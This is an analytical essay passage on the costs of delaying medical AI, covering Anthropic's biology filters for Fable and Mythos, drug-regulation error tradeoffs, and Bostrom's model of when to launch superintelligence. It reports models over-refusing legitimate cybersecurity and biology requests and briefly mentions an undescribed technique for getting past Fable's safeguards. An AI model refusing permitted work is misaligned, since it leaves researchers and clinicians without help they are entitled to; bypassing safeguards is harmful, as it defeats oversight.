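That part of the delay lasted about two months. On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained filter that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Patients could now ask Fable about symptoms and test results, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This is a considerable gap, because the company sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity.

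Experiments with Mythos 5.1 suggest what researchers without access are missing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company had the model design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and that two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs worked, across 12 targets, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. Most of the time and money in drug development goes into later stages, such as clinical trials, so this improvement does not mean that patients will get new drugs proportionally sooner.

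Researchers who need these abilities can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the American government. By September the first participants had joined, but only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a British university had to wait. By November Anthropic had expanded the programme and invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

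OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. The company concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Vetting can distinguish a vaccine laboratory from an attacker when both ask the same question, which a filter can't do. But it favours large institutions with compliance departments over a small laboratory or a doctor with a promising idea.

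Biomedical researchers' views are harder to find than the companies' admissions. Fable 5's launch drew a backlash over the switching of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* attributes that backlash to AI researchers. Interconnects found the filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating for users, but accepted that Anthropic was being consistent. These complaints show that the filters hinder users. A count of abandoned or delayed projects would be better evidence of harm to patients, but there does not seem to be one.

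### How good the evidence of danger is

The filters are worth the useful work they block only if the model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique posted on LessWrong in September, objects that the assessment rests largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but had not disclosed any outside review of chemical and biological risks. The critique asks for independent verification so that the public knows how large the risk is. Scientists whose work the filter blocks have an equally good reason to want verification, because if Anthropic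 has overestimated the danger, the filter is blocking useful work unnecessarily.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites an Anthropic test of the newer model in which 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Yet none of the resulting reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. It evidently saves experts a lot of time, but this exercise does not show whether it would bring a novice close to a working weapon.

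### Privacy and interrupted tasks

A safeguard can also deter a hospital from using a model without blocking any of its questions. Anthropic keeps users' prompts to Fable and its responses for 30 days by default to watch for misuse. Hospitals that handle patient records may want a supplier to keep none of this data.

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers, including some in health care and the public sector. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated monitoring runs there, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. Anthropic began offering the system in stages in autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use Fable without data retention in the meantime. A hospital that qualifies and sets up the system can use the monitoring without breaking its privacy rules.

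In the Claude app, a flagged biology question normally goes to Opus automatically, but software companies that build products on Fable have to configure this switch themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A maker of hospital software that overlooked this step could leave a clinician with an error message. Interruptions matter even more when a model works through a long task by itself. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

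### When the government cuts off access

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases.

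The withdrawal probably did not interrupt much patient care, because the models had only just come out, hospitals take months to put a new tool into use, and the controls did not cover Anthropic's older models. Users lost access because the government considered a safeguard too weak, and they regained it after further safety work. Someone who wants doctors to have the best models sooner could conclude that Anthropic should have spent more on its filters.

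The uncertainty may do more harm than the 19 days. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) calls the government's framework "voluntary" in name only. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the process was "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. He blamed earlier dismissiveness about the risks, which he said had left the government without the experts to judge them. A hospital that builds a service on the newest model now has to consider that the model might become unavailable at short notice.

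Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also affected civilian agencies. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to switch to other suppliers. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order.

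Anthropic's limits were terms of use that did not restrict what a health official could ask Claude. Officials lost access to Claude because of how the government responded to the company's position on weapons and surveillance. They could use rival chatbots instead, so citizens probably lost little beyond the time it took to switch. Switching would have taken much more work for an agency that had built Claude into its case-handling software.

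### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the usefulness a model loses when its developer makes it safe. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so comparing them gives an unusually clean measurement of the part of this loss that comes from filters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific computing, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Such averages are a poor guide to the loss for a toxicologist, whose entire work may involve topics the filters block.

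Training a model to behave as people want can leave it as useful as before, or make it more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rate a model's answers, then trained it to produce the kind they preferred. People preferred the resulting small model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The trained models became somewhat worse at reading comprehension and translation, but mixing in some of the original training text recovered most of the lost ability. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that similar training made small models worse at standard tests and large ones better.

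Both teams trained for helpfulness along with safety, so the gains do not prove that safety training by itself leaves helpfulness intact. Bai and colleagues also found that the two aims conflict, because a model can avoid harm by refusing too much. Anthropic saw the same conflict in Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. In tests of cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more legitimate ones. A month later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had a high rate of safe answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

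The improvement across the industry may be partly due to developers moving away from flat refusals. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 by grading the safety of its answers instead of having the model decide whether a request looked dangerous. A model trained this way can explain what a toxin does to the body and how doctors treat poisoning, but leave out how to make the toxin. OpenAI found that on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than an earlier model trained to refuse.

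Partial answers are harder to judge than refusals. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give the dose of an illegal drug that a user wanted to inject, then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic, which was deliberately strict in its grading, marked many such answers as failures, though a nurse who works with drug users might well have given the same advice. Partial answers are less useful to a vaccine researcher, because the step the model leaves out may be the one the researcher needs.

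## Weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of error

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude biology filter because a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Hospitals and regulators make the same kind of choice about any promising tool that nobody has fully tested. They risk harming people if they release it and denying people its benefits if they wait.

Statisticians who design drug trials call approving a drug that doesn't work a Type I error, and rejecting one that does a Type II error. With a fixed amount of evidence, a regulator can make either error rarer only by making the other more common. An agency that rejected every drug, for example, would never approve a useless one, but it would also reject every drug that works. More evidence makes both errors rarer, but patients have to wait while researchers collect it.

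### Why the harm of waiting is harder to see

If an X-ray tool misses a tumour and the patient dies, the hospital has a record of what the software did, and the family can complain, sue or go to a newspaper. If the patient dies because the hospital was still connecting the tool to its computers, the death certificate gives lung cancer as the cause, and the family probably never learns that the software existed. A researcher could estimate the number of such deaths but could not identify the patients.

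In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that newspapers write about the victims when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a bad drug, while people who die because a good one is unavailable lie in an "invisible graveyard". This gives officials a reason to prefer delay. AIDS patients in the late 1980s were a visible exception. They knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and their protests pushed the FDA towards faster access.

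Harm from a released AI tool can also be hard to see. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects that doctors could recognise as unusual, but a patient whose tumour the software missed looks like any other patient with a missed tumour. Nobody could have learned from a single patient how often Epic's sepsis tool failed. A hospital that trusts a bad tool may therefore escape blame, just as one that delays a good tool does.

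### What stricter drug approval cost

Economists have argued about these errors for over fifty years, mostly in connection with American drug law. Before 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted to stop companies from selling expensive drugs on exaggerated claims. His amendments required proof that a drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical testing. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but Congress might not have passed the new one without the alarm over the birth defects the drug had caused in Europe.

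*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman used data up to 1962 to build a model that predicted new drugs from market size. It projected about 41 a year after 1962. In a rougher comparison with Britain, the United States introduced slightly more new drugs in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

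Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. In that case, doctors should have abandoned many of the drugs introduced before 1962 as they gained experience with them, but sales held up. Reviews by the American Medical Association were less favourable to Peltzman's case. They found no established benefit for 8 of 80 drugs from just before the law and for 2 of 94 from after it, so the FDA may have kept out some ineffective drugs. Peltzman considered that difference too uncertain to rely on, and calculated that the money saved on useless drugs was in any case much less than the value of the good drugs lost. By his calculation, the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all American drug spending.

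That estimate is in dollars, based on what buyers were willing to pay, and it leaves out drug safety. Peltzman examined unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs in a separate study and concluded that including them made the estimated loss larger.

The same data show that hospitals were slow to adopt new drugs. A year after launch, drugs introduced just before the law had 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals, but less than 6% inside. After four years the gap had almost closed. Peltzman guessed that large institutions might fear the publicity when one wrong decision affects many patients, or that their committees might be slow. Wernz makes much the same complaint about hospital AI committees today.

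A recent follow-up, *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccine makers still ran large randomised trials, so this is evidence for faster testing and does not show that skipping the tests would have helped patients.

### A standard of proof that depends on the disease

Peltzman asked whether a law did more harm than good. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to work out how much proof a regulator should demand for each disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that this figure came from other industries, notably manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

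They replaced it with the threshold that minimises expected harm. A trial produces a score, which is the difference between treated and untreated patients relative to the variation one would expect by chance. The score averages zero if the drug is useless and some positive number *s* if it works, with a larger *s* for a larger trial. The best passing score is

*s*/2 − ln(*R*)/*s*

where *R* is the harm of rejecting a drug that works divided by the harm of approving a useless one, each multiplied by its probability. If the two harms are equally large and equally likely, *R* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the passing score lies halfway between what a useless drug and a working drug would be expected to get. The more harmful it is to reject a good drug, the lower the passing score.

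Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harms from American data on deaths and disability. On a scale from 0 to 1, they put the severity of pancreatic cancer at 0.71, prostate cancer at 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07. They assumed that a drug had an even chance of working. For pancreatic cancer, *R* is about 10 and the passing score is about 0.6, well below the conventional 1.96. For prostate cancer, *R* is about 0.7 and the passing score rises to 2.25.

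A useless pancreatic cancer drug would therefore have a 27.9% chance of approval, compared with 1.2% for a useless prostate cancer drug. The published version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% and 1.2–1.5%. The calculation also counts the harm of delay during the trial, because every extra participant postpones the drug for everyone. The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, less than half as many as the one for prostate cancer.

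The working paper only partly supports the view Tabarrok cites it for, that the FDA is far too conservative. For prostate cancer, diabetes and several other common conditions, its calculation gives a stricter standard of proof than the FDA's conventional threshold. If the same method were applied to AI, a tool for a deadly disease with no good treatment would need less evidence, and a tool for a mild condition that doctors already handle well would need more.

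The acceptable chance of approving a useless drug also depends heavily on a guess about how likely the drug is to work. For a pancreatic cancer drug, raising that guess from 50% to 60% raises the acceptable chance from 27.9% to 51.2%. A company that persuaded the regulator to be slightly more optimistic could therefore get a far easier test. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board including patients could advise on how to weigh the two errors, while FDA officials would still make the decision.

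The FDA has since moved a little in this direction. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), its draft guidance lets companies use trial designs that are not tied to the usual false-positive rate, in specific contexts and if the agency agrees. Companies must justify the design in other ways, including by showing how it would perform in a wide range of scenarios.

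### Comparing AI with the care people get

Zak Kohane, chair of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, published *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have* in October 2024. The question in the title matters because a tool that looks dangerous compared with a good doctor can still look valuable in a clinic that has no doctor. In Timmerman Report's *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes to Drive AI* (2024), Kohane suggests that nurse practitioners and physician assistants could use AI to fill in for missing primary care doctors, "because there's literally no doctor to replace".

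When her doctor died, Tammy MacDonald, a patient near Boston, needed refills of her blood pressure medicine and a follow-up after a breast cancer scare. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* reports that she called ten practices and none was taking new patients. At a few of them, the wait for a first appointment was 18 months to two years. An AI service that arranged her refills would not have to be as good as her old doctor to leave her better off. But if she could get a remote appointment with a human doctor, the service would have to be compared with that too, not only with no care at all.

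The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) bases a policy for governments on this comparison. The institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, criticizes health systems for two errors in how they judge new technology. In the first, which it calls "comparative distortion", officials examine the risks of adopting a tool but seldom the risks of going without it. The second, "proportionality distortion", is giving similar scrutiny to tools with very different risks. Appointment-scheduling software may then go through checks designed for software that makes diagnoses, which leaves reviewers less time for the dangerous products.

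The history of drug regulation supports the charge of comparative distortion, but the institute's figures don't show how much harm AI could prevent. The institute cites 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, good care could treat. Like Wernz's figure for medical errors, this measures the size of the problem, and many of those patients would still need a surgeon, a drug or a hospital bed after a correct diagnosis.

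The evidence that low-risk tools get too much scrutiny is weaker. The institute says that current systems "potentially" treat different tools the same way, but it doesn't count how many harmless products are delayed in review. In Britain, where many makers classify their own software, low-risk tools may even get too little central scrutiny. Local paperwork is a better example of the problem, because every hospital trust may repeat it regardless of the product.

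The institute still wants testing, with independent regulators who compare each tool with the care people actually get, demand more evidence for riskier uses and keep checking performance after release. It concedes that many of the tools with the greatest potential carry greater risk. Approving scheduling software with minimal review would therefore do little to close the gaps in care that the institute describes, and governments would still have to make hard decisions about diagnosis and triage.

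Delay may also fail to keep patients away from AI. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) reports that people already consult AI for medical advice whenever they like, and that the advice may not be very good. If a regulator holds back a tested medical assistant, some patients will ask a general chatbot instead. That strengthens the case for releasing the assistant, but only if a comparison has shown that it is better than the chatbot.

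Much of the institute's money comes from Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, which sells technology to governments. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025), Ellison gave it $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged another $218 million since. Agência Pública reports complaints from some current and former staff that the money brought an optimism about AI that leaves no room for nuance. The funding is a good reason to check the institute's claims about the benefits of AI, but the argument for counting the harm of delay is decades older than the institute and does not depend on it.

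### A worked example

Suppose that a diagnostic tool would prevent 100 deaths a year if it works as intended. It may instead have a hidden flaw, in which case it would cause 300 deaths in the year before anyone noticed. A year-long trial would find the flaw before release. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, releasing the tool now prevents 100 × (1 − *p*) deaths on average during that year and causes 300 × *p*. Release is better only if

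100 × (1 − *p*) > 300 × *p*

which means that *p* has to be below 100/400, or 25%. At a 10% chance of a flaw, immediate release saves 60 lives on average. At 40%, it costs 60.

Now suppose that hospitals monitor the tool closely and withdraw it after three months if it is flawed. The flaw then causes 75 deaths instead of 300, and the limit rises to 100/175, or about 57%. Good monitoring can therefore justify releasing a tool that would otherwise be too risky.

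The limit also moves with other assumptions. The table starts from the basic example and shows what happens when they change.

| Situation | Releasing now is better if the chance of a flaw is below |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 25% |
| Monitoring finds the flaw in three months | 57% |
| Monitoring has an even chance of finding it in three months, and otherwise takes a year | 35% |
| The trial takes six months instead of a year | 14% |
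| The tool has only a 50% chance of preventing any deaths | 17% |
| A scandal over the flaw delays another, equally good tool by a year | 20% |

A six-month trial lowers the limit because only 50 lives are lost while waiting for it. Someone worried about the harm of delay could therefore work to speed up trials, which would help patients whether or not the tool turned out to be flawed.

The three-month figure is optimistic for hospitals that are poorly equipped to measure what their tools do, as many NHS trusts are. If the flaw makes the tool miss tumours, even a well-equipped hospital may need to follow patients for a long time to notice it. A hospital that can't monitor a tool should use the 25% limit, or a lower one if the flaw could stay hidden for more than a year.

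Nobody knows the chance of a flaw in advance, either. Hospitals could look at how often similar tools have failed, but a company's own tests may be misleading, as Epic's were. One option is to introduce the tool in a few hospitals first. If a tenth of hospitals use it, the possible benefit and the possible harm both shrink to a tenth. The limit stays at 25%, but a wrong guess does less harm, and the other hospitals can learn from the result.

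### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example largely assumes the 100 prevented deaths. Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla have argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution. Hospitals have traditionally identified steps in care associated with good outcomes and measured those steps. But a tool can improve one step, such as spotting an abnormality, without helping any patient live longer.

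Trust is also hard to quantify. The last row of the table covers only one delayed tool, but the reaction to a scandal could affect many more. The thalidomide scandal contributed to a law that, by Peltzman's estimate, cut the flow of new drugs by more than half for years. People who want AI in hospitals quickly therefore also have reason to fear a bad early release.

Adopting AI also raises the question of consent, because a patient whose X-ray goes through new software may not know about it. The Tony Blair Institute compares adopting a risky technology to giving chemotherapy, which doctors use despite its toxicity because untreated cancer is worse. But a cancer patient can refuse chemotherapy, and the person who suffers the side effects is also the one who may be cured. Participants in a trial also agree to take part, and researchers watch for harm.

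The people who die from a flaw may also be different from those the tool saves. Suppose the tool works well for most patients but fails for an ethnic minority that was rare in its training data. The total might still favour release, although one group would bear all the harm and another would get all the benefit. Some people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If each death from the flaw counts double, the limit in the basic example drops from 25% to about 14%.

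### AI that uses up money without improving care

Delaying AI has an opportunity cost, which is the value of what people give up by choosing one option over another, and so does adopting it. In a June 2026 commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine, Hossein Estiri, a medical AI researcher at Harvard Medical School, argues that every dollar spent on AI that doesn't improve patients' outcomes is a dollar not spent on something that does. The same goes for the hours clinicians spend learning to use it. The Academy has not endorsed Estiri's view.

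Estiri's example of a useful but limited product is software that writes up consultations. Studies covering more than 2.5 million uses found that it saved about 20 minutes a day and reduced burnout. Estiri accepts that this has real value but describes it as clerical automation that does not advance a hospital's clinical mission. That seems too strict, because a doctor could spend the 20 minutes with patients. A hospital can measure whether doctors do so.

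Much of the evidence in the commentary is about business, such as a survey in which chief executives said that only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return. A project can fall short of that return and still help patients. The point about opportunity cost still holds, and the expense of AI makes it more pressing. Shah (2024) argues in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that the current ways of evaluating, regulating and paying for AI in American health care encourage uses that are likely to raise the total cost of care. If a hospital pays for an AI tool by leaving a nursing post empty, the comparison has to include the work the nurse would have done.

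Estiri writes in the commentary that few institutions can state how far a tool's performance may fall before they reassess it, or track whether it is falling. Estiri wants hospitals to decide, before deploying a tool, what would make them stop using it. Without such a rule, a hospital in the worked example might find the flaw after three months and still argue about it for the rest of the year.

### When "better than nothing" is the standard

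The case for judging AI against the care people would otherwise get is strongest where care is scarcest. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, and the Tony Blair Institute estimates that the country needs over 5,000. In rural Bangladesh, more than 75% of people turn first to informal providers, according to *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*. An X-ray tool that would be too inaccurate for a London hospital could still find many cancers and cases of tuberculosis in places where nobody reads the images.

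But almost any tool can pass a test that compares it with nothing. A company could sell its weaker product to poor countries, and a government could treat the software as a reason to stop training radiologists. The software would then be partly responsible for the lack of an alternative. It could also cause new harm, because a patient it wrongly declares healthy may stop looking for help when they might otherwise have continued.

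The Tony Blair Institute says it does not want different standards of safety or effectiveness for poorer countries, and warns that tools trained mainly on data from rich countries may work less well elsewhere. But Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former data analyst in its Africa unit, told Lighthouse Reports that senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about power supplies and cybersecurity when the institute was promoting new technology to African governments.

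Refusing the tool would not give Kenya more radiologists, and training thousands of them would take many years. A government could accept a tool because it is better than the present service, but require tests on local patients and set a date to compare it again with the best care the country could afford by then. The institute's proposal for periodic reassessment would allow this, provided that the later comparison is not with having no care at all.

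## The same choice for the most advanced AI systems

A hospital that finds a flaw in its X-ray tool can switch the tool off and go back to its old way of working. Some researchers fear that a future AI system could kill everyone, which would leave nobody to correct the mistake. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that the harm from delaying such a system could be great enough to justify that risk. The argument surprised many readers of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who became known for warning about human extinction.

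Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. He expects that it could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it did what people wanted. Meanwhile, 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

### Bostrom's life-expectancy model

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that launching the system kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

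(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* has to be below about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40. The condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to about 33%, still far above the 1-in-10 risk that some people consider intolerable.

### How long to wait

This first model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Each year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying (1 in 40), but it also lowers the risk of the launch. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

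(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

In the table, the risk starts at 50%. The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the remaining risks follow from the formula.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk remaining at launch | Best wait if future years count 3% less per year |
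|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | Never launch |
| 1% | None | 50% | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

In the second column, very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, and the longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. Researchers remove most of the danger within a year or two when progress is fast. If it is slow, another year makes the launch hardly any safer, and people keep dying in the meantime.

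The last column applies a discount rate, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33 years today and the 40 years as about 18. The possible gain falls from 35 times the present life expectancy to less than twice, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. With slow progress, the best choice at a 50% risk changes from launching at once to waiting for decades or forever. The case for launching quickly when safety research is going badly therefore depends on valuing one's thousandth year of life almost as much as the next one.

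Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch would be better, which restores some of the case for launching early. If life were twice as good, launching at once would again be the best choice at a 50% risk with 1% progress, even with discounting. If the improvement is large enough, discounting itself favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

He also takes into account that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. This makes the best waits somewhat longer. At a 20% risk and 10% progress, for example, the best wait rises from zero to 1.1 years.

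### Moving fast, then pausing

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Before the system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

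A month of waiting would then be most useful just after the system is ready. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years. In several, it's also best to reach that point sooner, because the most productive safety research can't start until then.

The advice relies on a burst of progress that nobody has yet observed, and on the system being safe to study. The calculation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows for the possibility that it isn't safe. An AI company that pauses is still exposed to danger from the systems it has already built, so pausing for another month is worthwhile only if the later protection outweighs that exposure. The company may also have more computing power when it resumes, which would change the course of its development.

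Bostrom would base the length of the pause on test results, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer delay if it keeps failing. He worries more about pauses that governments impose, because work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Badly designed rules could also slow useful applications and crowd out safety work with paperwork that does nothing about the real danger. He would prefer the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions. But he expects any such lead to be only a few months, so a pause of a year or more would probably need the agreement of rivals or governments.

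### How much risk to accept for wealth

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the benefit of longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for wealth alone. In his main example, which uses illustrative figures, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use.

Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of dying is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain from using the AI, so using it is worthwhile. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

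How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Under one common assumption, called logarithmic utility, they should continue for 40 years, ending up 55 times richer after accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If the appeal of money falls faster, as many economists think, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and with a total extinction risk of 4%. If each year of use carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, the cost is 12% from the start and they should not use the AI at all.

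The answer changes again if AI also reduces deaths. In a second version of the model, people face a single risk when they adopt the AI. If extra money loses its appeal at the faster rate, they should accept a risk of up to about 5% for the growth alone, and only 7% even if it made them infinitely wealthy. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. Jones explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", whereas each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

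Jones's model leaves out safety research, which could make waiting worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added safety research to the model and in August 2025 corrected an error in the code. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions where the original had missed this result.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now. If humanity dies out, there will be no later generations, and many people care about them even if they can't say how much. Bostrom mentions an earlier model by Binder (2021) that aims instead at the survival of humanity. Under Binder's rule, people should wait to launch as long as the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch is greater than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year.

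Suppose research reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, and nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Under Binder's rule, people should launch when the risk is down to about 1%, while Bostrom's formula allows a launch at 19%. The results differ mainly because Bostrom's formula uses an average person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying as the danger of waiting, and Binder's rule uses the 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. Someone who put the yearly chance of extinction at 1% would accept a launch risk of about 9% under Binder's rule, so concern for future generations doesn't always require a very long wait.

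Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of the population expected to die. On that reading, launching at a risk just under 97% is equivalent to killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that. Bostrom's gamble looks even worse to anyone who gives future generations some weight, because it carries a 97% chance that nobody survives, while the surviving 3% would be about 250 million people who could have children and rebuild. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, in which the death of a tenth of humanity is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction.

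One possible answer is that deliberately killing people is different from taking a risk that everyone shares. But a surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He accepts that asking for everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's model doesn't use people's actual answers to such questions.

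The most important objection for medicine is that people might live much longer even without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would change the result. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90% within five years, he says, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years does now. He also tests a sharp drop in deaths once the system is ready and finds that the best pauses get longer, though not dramatically when he discounts the future at 3%. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he expects that clinical trials and the time needed to reach patients worldwide would prevent a quick fall in deaths.

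Even if ordinary medicine, with or without AI, only halved the death rate, the highest acceptable risk for a launch under Bostrom's formula would fall from 19% to 10%, again assuming that research reduces the risk by 10% a year. People who want to delay superintelligence therefore have a reason to want good medical AI in hospitals soon, because fewer people would die during the delay.

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the postponement a kind of deniability clause, since Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first. That seems a little harsh, because Bostrom states in the paper's subtitle that it is about existing people. Still, policymakers are more likely to remember the comparison with surgery than what the model leaves out.

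### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

Bostrom and Jones mainly consider whether and when to take a single large risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology, sector by sector, when it might turn out to be very harmful. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually reveal harmful uses. If the disaster does occur, it occurs after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology by then cannot give it up, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output.

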